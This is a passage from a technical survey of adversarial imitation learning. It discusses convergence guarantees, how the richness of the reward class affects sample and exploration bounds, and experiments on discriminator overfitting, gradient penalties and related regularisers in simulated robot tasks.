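Chen and colleagues prove that training with such a penalty does settle in a much more general setting. Their rewards are the linear ones described earlier, with $q$ fixed features and the weight limit $\kappa$, and the policy may be a neural network. Each round consists of one gradient step on the reward and one on the policy. The theorem assumes that

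- every policy's state-action distribution approaches its long-run distribution at a geometric rate;
- the policy's log-probabilities, its long-run distribution and its action values change smoothly with the policy's weights;
- the features vary at a limited rate, and the gradient estimates are unbiased with bounded variance.

If the step sizes are small enough, about $1/\epsilon$ rounds, each using a batch of about $1/\epsilon$ samples, are enough to reach a point where the sum of the squared policy gradient and the squared length of another reward step is at most $\epsilon$. The policy must also learn more slowly than the reward, and the permitted ratio of the policy's step size to the reward's shrinks as $\mu$ does.

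Such a point is nearly stationary but may be far from a global optimum. Suppose the learner takes the expert's action with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$, and the only feature indicates whether it took that action. With $\kappa=1$, $\mu=0.3$ and no entropy bonus, the adversary sets the reward for the expert's action to 1, and the learner's gradient has size $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.01$ its square is about 0.0001, so the learner meets the criterion for $\epsilon=0.0001$ while taking the wrong action 99% of the time. The adversary's reward is right here, and the gradient is small because of the way $w$ controls the policy.

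The reward class affects the speed. One of the constants in the theorem grows with $\kappa\sqrt q$, where $q$ is the number of features, and the permitted step size for the reward can shrink as the square of that constant grows. Chen and colleagues also analyse a version that estimates the best reward afresh in every round. Its bound on the number of rounds is of order $1/\epsilon^2$ and includes the same squared constant divided by $\mu$, so it grows in proportion to $q$ when $q$ is large. These are upper bounds, so they may overstate the slowdown.

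### Kernel and network rewards in practice

Chen and colleagues compared a network reward with a kernel reward on Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum), MountainCar (driving a weak car up a hill) and Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot). For each task, they trained an expert and recorded 500 demonstrations. The network reward had hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. For the kernel reward, they froze the same two layers at their random starting values and trained only the last layer, which makes the reward linear in 512 random features.

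The network rewards did slightly better on average over five runs, but their training tended to be unstable and took longer to converge. Searching more thoroughly for the worst reward, by taking ten gradient steps on the kernel reward in each round instead of one, made little difference.

The comparison is close to a direct test of richness because the two rewards have the same architecture, but the controls on their weights differed. The kernel reward had the limit $\kappa$ and the penalty, while the network reward used weight normalisation, which separates the length of each weight vector from its direction. Chen and colleagues chose the step sizes that gave the highest return, and the network reward might have been more stable with smaller steps. They updated the policy with proximal policy optimisation, which the theorem does not cover.

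### Why a perfect match may not last

The state we want may not even be a stationary point. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) models GAIL's training as a system of differential equations for the discriminator and the policy, with no limit on which functions either can represent. In the desired state, the policy equals the expert's and the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. In that state, the equations leave the discriminator unchanged but generally still change the policy.

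Once every action earns the same reward, only the entropy bonus remains in the GAIL learner's objective, so the policy drifts away from the expert's. Luo and colleagues conclude that GAIL can't converge to the expert's policy even with unlimited data and model capacity. They also show that the desired state, where the policy matches the expert's, becomes an equilibrium if the bonus's weight $\lambda$ is 0.

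The drift can be small. In a one-step task with two actions, suppose the expert goes left with probability 0.8 and the discriminator always responds optimally. The learner then minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus $\lambda$ times its entropy. It goes left with probability about 0.76 when $\lambda=0.1$ and about 0.796 when $\lambda=0.01$. If the expert always goes left, the learner does so about 99.9% of the time even with $\lambda=0.1$. The designer can therefore reduce the bias by lowering $\lambda$, but a richer reward class would not remove it because the discriminator is already unrestricted.

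Luo and colleagues then design a correction that makes training converge to the desired state in a simplified one-step setting, provided that it starts close enough. The correction to the policy requires the expert's action probabilities, which the learner doesn't have. Their practical algorithm, C-GAIL, therefore keeps the policy's objective unchanged and only adds a penalty of $\tfrac{k}{2}(D-\tfrac12)^2$ to the discriminator's. They acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step setting.

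The penalty still works well in experiments. Luo and colleagues added it to GAIL-DAC, a variant of GAIL that reuses old data, and trained on simulated robots with four demonstrations. Training converged about five times faster on Hopper and twice as fast on Half-Cheetah, and the swings in return on Ant shrank by a factor of about ten. A diffusion-based variant had outperformed the expert on Ant, and adding the penalty lowered its return from 5,143 to 4,207, close to the expert's 4,228.

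These results do not confirm the entropy explanation, since C-GAIL keeps the entropy bonus. A simpler explanation is that the penalty damps oscillations, as friction does in the pendulum example, by pulling the adversary back towards a neutral reward.

### Problems that stay easy with the richest class

If the environment has finitely many states and the learner knows its transition probabilities, the oscillations and poor stationary points are avoidable. The learner can choose its occupancy measure directly. A non-negative function $\rho$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the flow into every state equals the flow out:

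$$\sum_a \rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),$$

where $p_0$ is the distribution of the starting state. These constraints are linear. For each candidate reward, the gap between expert and learner is also linear in $\rho$, and the largest of any collection of linear functions is convex. The problem is therefore convex for every reward class, however rich.

For the class of all functions with values in $[-1,1]$, the learner's problem is a linear programme. The learner minimises $\sum_{s,a}u(s,a)$, where each $u(s,a)$ must be at least as large as both $\hat\rho_E(s,a)-\rho(s,a)$ and its negative. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the programme has 20,000 unknowns, 1,000 equations and 20,000 inequalities, not counting the constraint that $\rho$ is non-negative. A much smaller class of neural networks can be harder to optimise over, because evaluating the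 objective even once requires finding the network that maximises the gap in expected reward between the expert and the learner.

Convexity is lost when the learner adjusts action probabilities instead. Suppose a task requires the right choice at two successive steps, and the learner makes each correctly with probability $p$. The gap is $1-p^2$, which is 1 at $p=0$ and 0 at $p=1$. At $p=0.5$ it is 0.75, but a convex function with the same endpoints could be at most 0.5. Averaging the occupancy measures of the $p=0$ and $p=1$ policies does give a gap of 0.5, because the average corresponds to tossing a coin before the episode and following one of the two policies throughout.

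The direct approach needs too much memory for robots. Each observation of Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, has 17 numbers, so a grid with ten values for each would have $10^{17}$ states. But the small case shows that a rich reward class does not by itself make the optimisation hard.

### Why very wide networks help

Some proofs of global convergence for neural networks rely on a related simplification. Consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units, whose output is

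$$f(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m b_i\max(0,w_i\cdot z),$$

with fixed signs $b_i$ and random starting weights of ordinary size. Suppose training moves the weights a total distance $B$, spread evenly over the units. Each unit moves only $B/\sqrt m$, and only a fraction of about $B/\sqrt m$ of the units cross the bend in the ReLU. All the others remain linear in their weights. Adding up the errors shows that the whole network differs from a linear function of its weights by at most about $B^2/\sqrt m$. With $B=10$, reducing this to 0.1 takes a million hidden units.

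If the reward is nearly linear in its weights, the search for the worst reward is nearly a concave problem, and local maxima are no longer a serious obstacle. Adding units can therefore make optimisation easier. But a wide network behaves like a kernel class as long as its weights stay near their starting values, so the result doesn't show that gradient ascent can search all the rewards a large network could represent.

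*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks* (2020) proves that GAIL with network rewards and policies converges to a global optimum. Luo and colleagues describe the assumptions of this proof, and of an earlier one for linear control problems, as strong. These assumptions include independent samples and a linear Markov decision process, in which transition probabilities and rewards are linear in known features. Consecutive steps of a robot's run are not independent, and such features are rarely available for robots. Luo and colleagues also cite *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence* (2020), which assumes a strongly concave objective. Linear rewards with a quadratic penalty satisfy that condition, but an ordinary discriminator network does not. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025)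 also studies global optimality, for networks with more weights than the task requires.

### Exploring an unknown environment

When the learner does not know the transition probabilities, it must use episodes to learn what its actions do. Theorists measure the resulting shortfall by the regret, which is how much more total reward the expert collects than the learner over $K$ episodes, under the single reward in the class that makes this gap largest.

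For linear problems, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, bound the regret of an algorithm that plans optimistically. With $d$ features, $H$ steps per episode and $N$ demonstrations, the average regret per episode is of order

$$\frac{H^2 d^{3/2}}{\sqrt K}+\frac{H^{3/2}d}{\sqrt N},$$

up to logarithms. To keep both terms constant when the number of features doubles, the learner needs eight times as many episodes and four times as many demonstrations. However, the transitions depend on features as well as the reward, so $d$ doesn't isolate the effect of a richer reward class.

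For general classes, covering numbers are not enough to describe exploration, because the learner chooses where to collect its data. The extra measure is the eluder dimension, which counts how often a new observation can reveal something that earlier ones did not. For a class of functions $g$ that measure how wrong a candidate is, take the longest sequence of state-action pairs $z_1,\dots,z_L$ such that, for every $t$, some $g$ in the class satisfies

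$$\sum_{l<t}|g(z_l)|\le\epsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad |g(z_t)|\ge\epsilon.$$

The length $L$ is the eluder dimension at accuracy $\epsilon$. At each step of the sequence, some candidate that was accurate on all earlier steps is wrong on the current one.

Linear functions of $d$ features have an eluder dimension of $d$, up to logarithmic factors. A class of a million functions on a million pairs, each equal to 1 on its own pair and 0 elsewhere, has an eluder dimension of a million, because visiting one pair reveals nothing about the others. The logarithm of the class's size is only 14.

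### Where the reward class enters the bounds

Two recent algorithms show how much depends on what the learner estimates. OPT-AIL, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, estimates action values. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* summarises its requirements, for rewards of at most 1 per step, as

$$N\approx\frac{H^2\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}{\epsilon^2},\qquad K\approx\frac{H^4\,d_{\mathrm{GEC}}\,\log(\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}\,\mathcal N_{\mathcal Q})+H^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

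up to logarithms. Here $\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}$ and $\mathcal N_{\mathcal Q}$ are the covering numbers of the reward and action-value classes, and $d_{\mathrm{GEC}}$ is a relative of the eluder dimension that measures how hard the environment is to explore. In the number of episodes, $\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}$ is multiplied by this difficulty.

The same paper introduces MB-AIL, which estimates the transition probabilities instead. Each episode has four steps.

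1. Run the current policy and store what happens.
2. Update the reward against the record of all earlier episodes, using an online learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed reward.
3. Keep every transition model that explains the stored data almost as well as the best one.
4. Choose the policy and the remaining model that together promise the highest return under the current reward.

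The last step makes the learner try actions whose results are uncertain. The final policy picks one of the $K$ policies at random before each episode. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the requirements are of order

$$N\approx\frac{\sigma_E^2\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}{\epsilon},$$
$$K\approx\frac{1+\sigma^2\big(d_E\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal P}+\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}\big)}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{d_E\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal P}+\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}}{\epsilon}.$$

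Here $\sigma_E^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are the largest variances of the return for the expert and for any policy considered, and $\mathcal N_{\mathcal P}$ measures the size of the class of transition models, whose eluder dimension is $d_E$. The reward class enters only through its covering number, in a term that $d_E$ does not multiply.

With $\epsilon=0.1$, variances of 0.25, $d_E=20$, $\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal P}=50$ and $\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}=10$, the formulas give 350 demonstrations and about 35,000 episodes, ignoring constants. Squaring the number of candidate rewards doubles $\log\mathcal N_{\mathcal R}$, which doubles the demonstrations to 700 but adds only 350 episodes, about 1%. The increase in episodes is small because transition probabilities are the same under every reward, so one learned model can be used to plan against all of them.

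At the other extreme, a class with a single known reward turns the task into ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner then needs no demonstrations but still has to explore.

### What the lower bounds establish

The paper also proves lower bounds for a family of hard problems. An algorithm that succeeds on all of them with probability at least one half needs

$$N=\Omega\big(\max\{\sigma^2/\epsilon^2,\ \sigma^2\log^2|\mathcal R|\}\big),\qquad K=\Omega\big(\sigma^2\log^2|\mathcal P|\;e^{-N}/\epsilon^2\big),$$

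where the full theorem has further terms in the bound on $K$. The bound on $N$ seems to show that richness must cost demonstrations, but the theorem applies only when $\epsilon$ is below a constant divided by $\log|\mathcal R|$. In that range, $\log^2|\mathcal R|$ is never more than a constant times $1/\epsilon^2$, so the reward class adds nothing to the order of the bound. The MB-AIL paper itself describes the missing factor of $\log|\mathcal R|$ between its upper and lower bounds as an open problem.

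The proof also needs a repair because it sets the probability of choosing the wrong reward to one half. The constant in front of $1/\epsilon^2$ is then negative, since $\log 2$ is about 0.69. Requiring a lower probability of error fixes this for sufficiently large reward classes. Foster and colleagues had already proved the $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$ rate for stochastic experts, so the rate does not depend on this proof.

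The bound on $K$ is informative only when there are very few demonstrations. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, $\log|\mathcal P|=50$ and $\epsilon=0.004$, the displayed expression is about 39 million episodes without the factor $e^{-N}$, but with that factor it falls below one episode at 20 demonstrations. At the same accuracy, the bound on $N$ already requires about 16,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. These results therefore leave open how much interaction a richer reward class requires.

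### Experiments on reward size and interaction

In experiments with 64 demonstrations and three random seeds, OPT-AIL needed 2.4 to 3.5 times as many environment steps as MB-AIL on three simulated robots. On Walker2d, halving the reward network's width from 256 units changed the return only from 4,170 to 4,110, and removing one of its two layers gave 4,125. Reducing the policy network from 1,024 units to 256 lowered the return to 705. A small reward network was enough for this task, but the test provides little evidence about the cost of a much larger one.

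In a second experiment, on a nine-by-nine grid with a single demonstration, learning improved when larger blocks of cells had to share the same reward. The learner received a reward of 1 whenever it met a state-action pair from the demonstration, so no adversary chose the rewards. Larger blocks spread this reward to neighbouring cells, and the extra guidance could explain the improvement without reference to the difficulty of exploration.

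### Two penalties and a faster rate

Dually Regularized AIL, the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, reduces the error to order $1/K+1/N$ by changing the objective. The adversary's objective includes a quadratic penalty $\psi$ on its reward, averaged over expert and learner data and multiplied by $\alpha/2$. The learner's objective includes a penalty of $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of its policy from a fixed reference policy, such as a cloned or uniformly random policy.

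A quadratic penalty on the reward turns a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt N$ into a loss of order $1/N$. With a single feature and a sampling error of $\delta$, the adversary loses $\delta^2/(2\alpha)$ compared with its best choice.

The KL penalty does the same for the policy. The best response to estimated action values $Q$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, which changes smoothly with $Q$. The loss from an error in $Q$ is therefore proportional to the square of the error, whereas a learner that always takes the action that looks best can lose an amount proportional to the error itself. A version of the eluder dimension bounds the sum of the squared uncertainties over all $K$ episodes, so their average falls as $1/K$, up to logarithmic factors.

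This bound depends on the reward class in more places than MB-AIL's does. The class's covering number affects both $N$ and $K$, and its own eluder dimension affects $K$. The eluder dimension matters because the adversary updates the reward after every episode, and the reward can keep changing if members of the class can agree on all past visits but differ on the next one. For rewards linear in $d$ features, both measures are of order $d$, up to logarithms.

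Zhou and colleagues assume Bellman completeness for every reward in the reward class, so the action-value class must contain the penalised reward plus the backup of every value function that the algorithm might produce. Adding candidate rewards may therefore force the designer to enlarge the action-value class, whose size and eluder dimension also affect $K$. MB-AIL avoids this because it plans with a learned model.

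The fast rate applies to the penalised game, and turning it into a bound on the value gap takes one more step. Suppose the algorithm has solved that game to within $\epsilon$. The expert's own policy is one of the learner's options, and its penalised value is at most 0. The learner's penalised value under the true reward is therefore at most $\epsilon$. Removing the penalties gives

$$V_{r^*}(\pi_E)-V_{r^*}(\bar\pi)\ \le\ \epsilon+\psi(r^*)+\tau\,C_E,$$

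where $\bar\pi$ is the learned policy and $C_E$ is the expert's total expected KL divergence from the reference policy over an episode.

With 10 steps, rewards between $-1$ and $1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, $\psi(r^*)$ can be as large as 0.5. If the expert is deterministic and the reference policy is uniform over four actions, $C_E$ is $10\log 4\approx 13.9$, which adds about 0.14 when $\tau=0.01$. More demonstrations or episodes do not reduce either term.

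To make both terms as small as $\epsilon$, the designer must shrink $\alpha$ and $\tau$ in proportion to $\epsilon$. But the bound on the penalised game contains $1/\alpha$ and $1/\tau$, so the required numbers of demonstrations and episodes grow as $1/\epsilon^2$ again. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the fast rates don't carry over directly to the ordinary value gap. Both terms are smaller when the true reward is zero on most steps, since $\psi(r^*)$ is then small, and when the reference policy is close to the expert's.

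## Overfitting by trained discriminators: what the experiments show

The bounds on estimation error cover the worst reward in the class. A trained discriminator is only one member of that class, and gradient training may have fitted it to much less noise than the worst case allows. Experiments can measure how much.

In this section, $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that $(s,a)$ came from the expert. Most of the later experiments use this convention, which is the reverse of Ho and Ermon's.

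### A definition and a test

A discriminator overfits when it separates the demonstrations from learner data by features that would not separate fresh data from the same expert. If $r$ is the reward it defines, the amount of overfitting is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[r],$$

the average reward on the recorded demonstrations minus the average on the expert's true distribution. This can't exceed the uniform deviation of any class that contains $r$.

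Suppose a robot arm starts each episode to the left or right of centre with equal probability, and all three demonstrations happen to start on the left. A reward of 1 for starting on the left and 0 otherwise averages 1 on the demonstrations and 0.5 on the learner's episodes. It would also average 0.5 on new expert episodes, so the 0.5 difference is entirely due to overfitting.

The test needs some demonstrations that the discriminator never trains on.

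1. Before training, set aside a few complete demonstrations. Setting aside random state-action pairs isn't enough, because neighbouring steps of one demonstration are nearly identical.
2. Train the discriminator and the policy on the rest.
3. At several points during training, average the discriminator's scores over the training demonstrations, the held-out demonstrations and some new learner episodes.
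4. Compare the first two averages. A gap larger than sampling error means that the discriminator has overfitted.

The invented scores below show how the test distinguishes overfitting from other conditions.

| Condition | Training demonstrations | Held-out demonstrations | New learner episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Correct but saturated | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Real but irrelevant difference | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
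| No difference found | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A saturated discriminator correctly identifies the expert's pairs, but its reward is almost flat wherever the learner goes. If $D$ is 0.0001 ten metres from the road and 0.001 five metres from it, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ differs by only about 0.0009 between the two places, so the learner gets almost no indication of which way to drive.

A difference between the expert and learner videos can be real but irrelevant, such as a blue wall behind the robot in every expert video and a grey wall behind the learner. Held-out videos from the same room also show the blue wall, so testing on them reveals no overfitting, and recording more videos there would not help. The experimenter can detect this problem by changing the colour of the wall in the images and checking whether the scores change.

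Another possibility is that training is unstable, which would make scores swing from one checkpoint to the next and returns vary widely across random seeds.

The test is noisy when there are few demonstrations, and it can miss overfitting that the policy has already learned. In the earlier two-state example, the learner took the wrong action in some episodes to reproduce a chance frequency of 55%. Once the learner matches that frequency, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and the last row of the table applies. The experimenter can still find the error by training a second discriminator to separate the learner from half of the held-out demonstrations and scoring it on the other half.

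The published experiments mostly measure the return under the environment's own reward, which the learner never sees, rather than overfitting directly. This is the right way to measure the value gap, but overfitting, saturation, irrelevant differences and instability can all lower the return, so a higher return does not show which of these problems a method has fixed.

### Changing the size of the network

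Based on their theory, Xu and colleagues expected a discriminator with fewer layers to have a smaller estimation error. But in their 2020 experiments with GAIL on simulated robots, reducing the number of layers had no significant effect on performance. They used three tasks and three random seeds, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues ran a far larger comparison, training more than 500,000 policies. In five of the tasks a robot had to walk or run, and in the others a five-fingered robot hand had to open a door, hammer a nail or align a pen. The door and hammer tasks had both human demonstrations and synthetic ones from a trained policy. The learner received 11 demonstrations per task, thinned to every 20th state-action pair.

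In the main experiment, Orsini and colleagues drew 43 settings independently at random for each run. To judge a setting such as network depth, they reported the 95th percentile of returns among all runs with a given depth, which is roughly the return a designer could expect from the best of 13 random attempts. They averaged each run's returns over training, so fast learning raised the score.

A discriminator with a single hidden layer gave the best results on every task. The width of that layer mattered little unless it was very small, but narrower networks did significantly better with human demonstrations. Regularisation (any technique that restrains the discriminator) and lower discriminator learning rates also helped more with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues suggest that discriminators overfit more easily to the quirks of human demonstrations than to those of a trained policy.

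The random draws strengthen the design because the comparison between sizes doesn't depend on one learning rate that happens to suit one of them. The result fits the capacity account but doesn't rule out the alternatives. A narrower network usually also changes its output more slowly at a given learning rate. Lower learning rates helped on the same tasks, so the wide networks may have produced near-certain outputs too early instead of memorising the demonstrations.

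The 2025 MB-AIL experiment described earlier varied the size of the reward network too, but it tried only smaller networks, on a single task.

Orsini and colleagues also changed the reward class by removing the action from the network's inputs. The state-only class is contained in the class that also uses actions, since a network of the same shape can give the action zero weight. With synthetic demonstrations, including actions helped on most tasks, although states alone did almost as well. With human demonstrations, leaving the actions out gave better results.

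Their explanation for the human data is a difference in episode length, not overfitting. The human demonstrators decided when to stop, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the learner may have had to make a similar movement at a different speed. Its actions would then really differ from the humans' actions, including those in held-out demonstrations. A smaller reward class helps in this case, but more demonstrations would not.

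### What a gradient penalty limits

A gradient penalty discourages the discriminator from changing too sharply with its input. In its usual form, training adds the term

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert-1\big)^2\Big]$$

to the discriminator's loss. The points $x$ lie on straight lines between expert pairs and learner pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A discriminator with slope 1 at all these points pays nothing.

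Xu and colleagues trained GAIL with the penalty weight $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, and a discount factor of 0.999. Returns were better with $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$ than with $\lambda=0$ or $\lambda=10$. They interpret the penalty as a limit on the complexity of the discriminator class, because it favours 1-Lipschitz functions and so leaves fewer candidate rewards. On this reading, the class is too rich at $\lambda=0$ and too restricted at $\lambda=10$.

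If the discriminator's slope is at most 1 everywhere, its scores on a fresh expert pair and the nearest recorded pair can differ by at most the distance between them. A discriminator that scores each recorded pair high and everything 0.01 away low needs a much steeper slope.

But the limit may be weak in practice. Ten thinned demonstrations of a walking robot contain about 500 pairs, each with 17 numbers for the state and 6 for the action. If such pairs were spread evenly over a 23-dimensional unit cube, at least half of all new pairs would differ from every recorded pair by more than 0.37 in at least one coordinate. Real movements fill much less of the space, so the distances are probably smaller, but we can't conclude from the penalty's form alone that it prevents overfitting with so few pairs.

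The penalty also affects training in ways that would matter even with unlimited demonstrations. A gradual slope between the learner's pairs and the expert's gives the policy a direction for improvement that a saturated discriminator doesn't provide. The usual penalty penalizes slopes below 1 as well as above, so it also makes flat regions steeper. A discriminator that can't change sharply between nearby inputs may also change less from one update to the next, which would give the policy a steadier reward.

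A poor result at $\lambda=10$ is inconclusive, because too strong a penalty could also prevent the discriminator from distinguishing the learner from the expert when demonstrations are plentiful.

### Why some learners need the penalty more

In *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022) found a much larger effect. They studied off-policy learners, which reuse data from earlier policies. These learners estimate the value of an action by bootstrapping, which means adjusting each estimate towards the immediate reward plus their estimate for the next state.

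Their experiments used six simulated control tasks, up to ten demonstrations of about 50 pairs each, and five random seeds. Without a gradient penalty, the learner collected hardly any reward. Spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix so that it stretches no vector by more than a factor of about 1, helped slightly. Also randomly varying the expert labels helped considerably more, but the learner's return was still far below the expert's. With the gradient penalty, the learner came close to the expert's return, and the other techniques then added little. The difference was small only on the easiest task, balancing a double pendulum.

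In the same test, by contrast, on-policy GAIL, which trains only on fresh episodes, did not need the penalty to reach its best performance. The penalty slowed learning on Ant and Half-Cheetah but sped it up on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, the hardest task.

Blondé and colleagues trace the contrast to the narrow peaks of reward that an overfitted discriminator produces around the demonstrated pairs. A learner that adds up rewards over a long episode partly averages these peaks out, but one that bootstraps passes them on to its estimated action values, and its policy then learns to aim for them.

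Overfitting is part of this explanation, but the return can't confirm that part. A discriminator can also have narrow peaks because the expert behaves very precisely. Fresh expert data would then fall on the same peaks, and the off-policy learner would still have trouble with them. The contrast between the two kinds of learner shows that the penalty's benefit depends heavily on how the learner estimates values, as well as on how much the discriminator memorises.

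Blondé and colleagues also derive a bound of $\delta/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2C}$ on the slope of the action value when the reward's slope is at most $\delta$, where $C$ measures how strongly the environment and the policy amplify small differences. The formula can't be right in general, because the proof assumes that the squared length of a sum is at most the sum of the squared lengths.

For example, suppose the state is a single number $s$ that never changes, the policy always takes the same action, and the reward is $\delta s$. Then $C=1$ and the action value is $\delta s/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, its slope is $100\delta$, but the formula's upper bound is only about $7.1\delta$.

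The ordinary triangle inequality instead gives a bound of $\delta/(1-\gamma L)$ when $\gamma L<1$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which one step can amplify the difference between two state-action pairs. Limiting the slope of the reward therefore still limits the slope of the action values, which is the main conclusion. But this limit applies to the exact action values, however the learner estimates them, so the theorem doesn't explain why the penalty is decisive only for off-policy learners.

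### Good results without a penalty

Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularisers and found that spectral normalisation did best overall. It was followed closely by gradient penalties, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and weight decay (pulling all the weights towards zero), which performed about equally well. On Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, off-policy learners did very well with no explicit regulariser. Regularisation mattered more on Humanoid and the robot-hand tasks.

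These results conflict with those of Blondé and colleagues, who could not get an unpenalised off-policy learner to work on the same four robots. The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, an unregularised discriminator did best with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, between 100 and 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Regularisers that act inside the network, such as spectral normalisation and dropout, made performance much less sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate.

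Lowering the learning rate does not change the set of functions the network can represent. If a lower learning rate works about as well as a gradient penalty, the penalty's benefit need not come from removing rewards from the class. Capacity could still explain the benefit if the relevant class is the set of rewards that training can reach, because a lower learning rate shrinks that set. With an optimiser such as Adam, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, 100,000 steps can move a weight by at most about 0.1 at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and about 10 at $10^{-4}$.

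The success of dropout and weight decay is also consistent with both explanations. Blondé and colleagues point out that these methods limit the slope of the network indirectly, which fits the smoothness explanation. The best settings were severe, with dropout removing half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden activations. Such settings limit what the discriminator can memorise, but they also reduce its confidence about real differences.

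One regulariser gave opposite results in the two studies. It changes the discriminator's loss to treat learner data as unlabelled, since some of it may already be as good as the expert's. In Blondé and colleagues' experiments, it prevented the learner from matching the expert on any task. On Hopper, the return levelled off at about 1,000, which they attribute to a policy that only stays upright until the time limit. Orsini and colleagues found that it worked better than spectral normalisation on the two tasks with human demonstrations.

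The Hopper result also illustrates a weakness of return as a measure of imitation. The common reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so a learner can gain reward by making the episode last longer. Orsini and colleagues found that without a correction for this bias, the formula did much better than its alternatives on tasks where episodes vary in length and long episodes are good. They attribute much of the learning on those tasks to the bias, so a policy could achieve a decent return even if the discriminator had overfitted.

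A side experiment in the same study comes closer to showing memorisation. Orsini and colleagues added expert pairs, with rewards assigned by the discriminator, to the data used to update the policy. On Humanoid, even one expert pair for every 256 learner pairs significantly reduced performance. They suspect that the discriminator had overfitted and gave the expert pairs too high a reward. Repeating the experiment with held-out expert pairs would test this, since a discriminator that had only memorised its training pairs would not reward the held-out pairs as highly.

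Varying both the number of demonstrations and $\lambda$ would help distinguish the two explanations of why the gradient penalty works. If it works by reducing overfitting, the best $\lambda$ should fall as the number of demonstrations grows, because a richer class overfits less with more data. If it works mainly by stabilizing training, the best $\lambda$ should change much less.

### Failures with plentiful data

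Training can also fail when there is so much expert data that overfitting is unlikely. In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used one million expert data points on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2d, and ran each experiment 11 times with different random seeds. For the three algorithms with deterministic policies, more than 36% of the runs on average failed early in training and never recovered. The two algorithms with stochastic policies always converged, but took about ten times as long as the successful deterministic runs.

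Wang and colleagues treat a deterministic policy as the limit of a random one whose variance shrinks to zero. The policy's gradient then contains the difference between the expert's action and the learner's, divided by that variance. For a difference of 0.1, this ratio is 10 when the variance is 0.01 and 1,000 when it is 0.0001. Their proof covers the ideal discriminator, which is computed from the exact expert and learner distributions and so can't overfit.

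The reward formula contributes to the problem because $-\log(1-D)$ grows without bound as $D$ approaches 1. It is 0.69 at $D=0.5$ and 13.8 at $D=0.999999$. Wang and colleagues clip large rewards, which restores stability while keeping the faster learning of deterministic policies. Clipping also shrinks the reward class, since it removes every reward above the threshold. A smaller class can reduce overfitting, but with a million data points that is unlikely to explain the improved return.

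### Information bottlenecks and irrelevant features

In 2018 Peng and colleagues proposed an information bottleneck for the discriminator. The discriminator first turns each input into a random code and then classifies the code. A penalty, or an adjustable limit, controls how much information the code carries about the input.

In a simple version, the code is one number with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Its average is $m$ for expert pairs and $-m$ for learner pairs, and the two kinds of pairs are equally common. The usual measure of information, the average KL divergence from a standard normal distribution, is then $m^2/2$. A limit of 0.5 on this measure allows $m=1$, and the best classifier using the code is right 84% of the time. With a limit of 0.1, it is right only 67% of the time.

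These figures apply even if the original pairs are perfectly separable and the demonstrations are unlimited. The bottleneck can discourage the discriminator from storing details of individual demonstrations, but it also prevents saturation directly, so we can't tell from an improvement in return which effect was responsible. Xu and colleagues say that the technique improves GAIL in practice but lacks a rigorous explanation. Blondé and colleagues left it out of their comparison, partly because they regard it as a way of smoothing the labels.

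Zolna and colleagues worked on discriminators that rely on features unrelated to the task. Blondé and colleagues list the Zolna group's 2019 method among the remedies for overfitting and say it enriches the expert data with task-specific variations. For instance, a designer might randomly recolour the walls in the expert's videos so that wall colour no longer identifies the expert.

Recolouring the images can address two separate problems, only one of which is overfitting by the definition used here. If the expert always works in front of a blue wall, the wall is a real difference between expert and learner, so the discriminator's reliance on it is not overfitting, and recolouring removes the difference. If the expert works in many rooms but the few recorded demonstrations happen to share one wall colour, the reliance is overfitting, and recolouring supplies some of the missing variety. In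 both cases the designer has to know that the colour is irrelevant. A smaller network, chosen without that knowledge, might still use the colour and ignore the position of the robot's hand, because colour can be the easier feature to compute.

### Discriminators built on diffusion models

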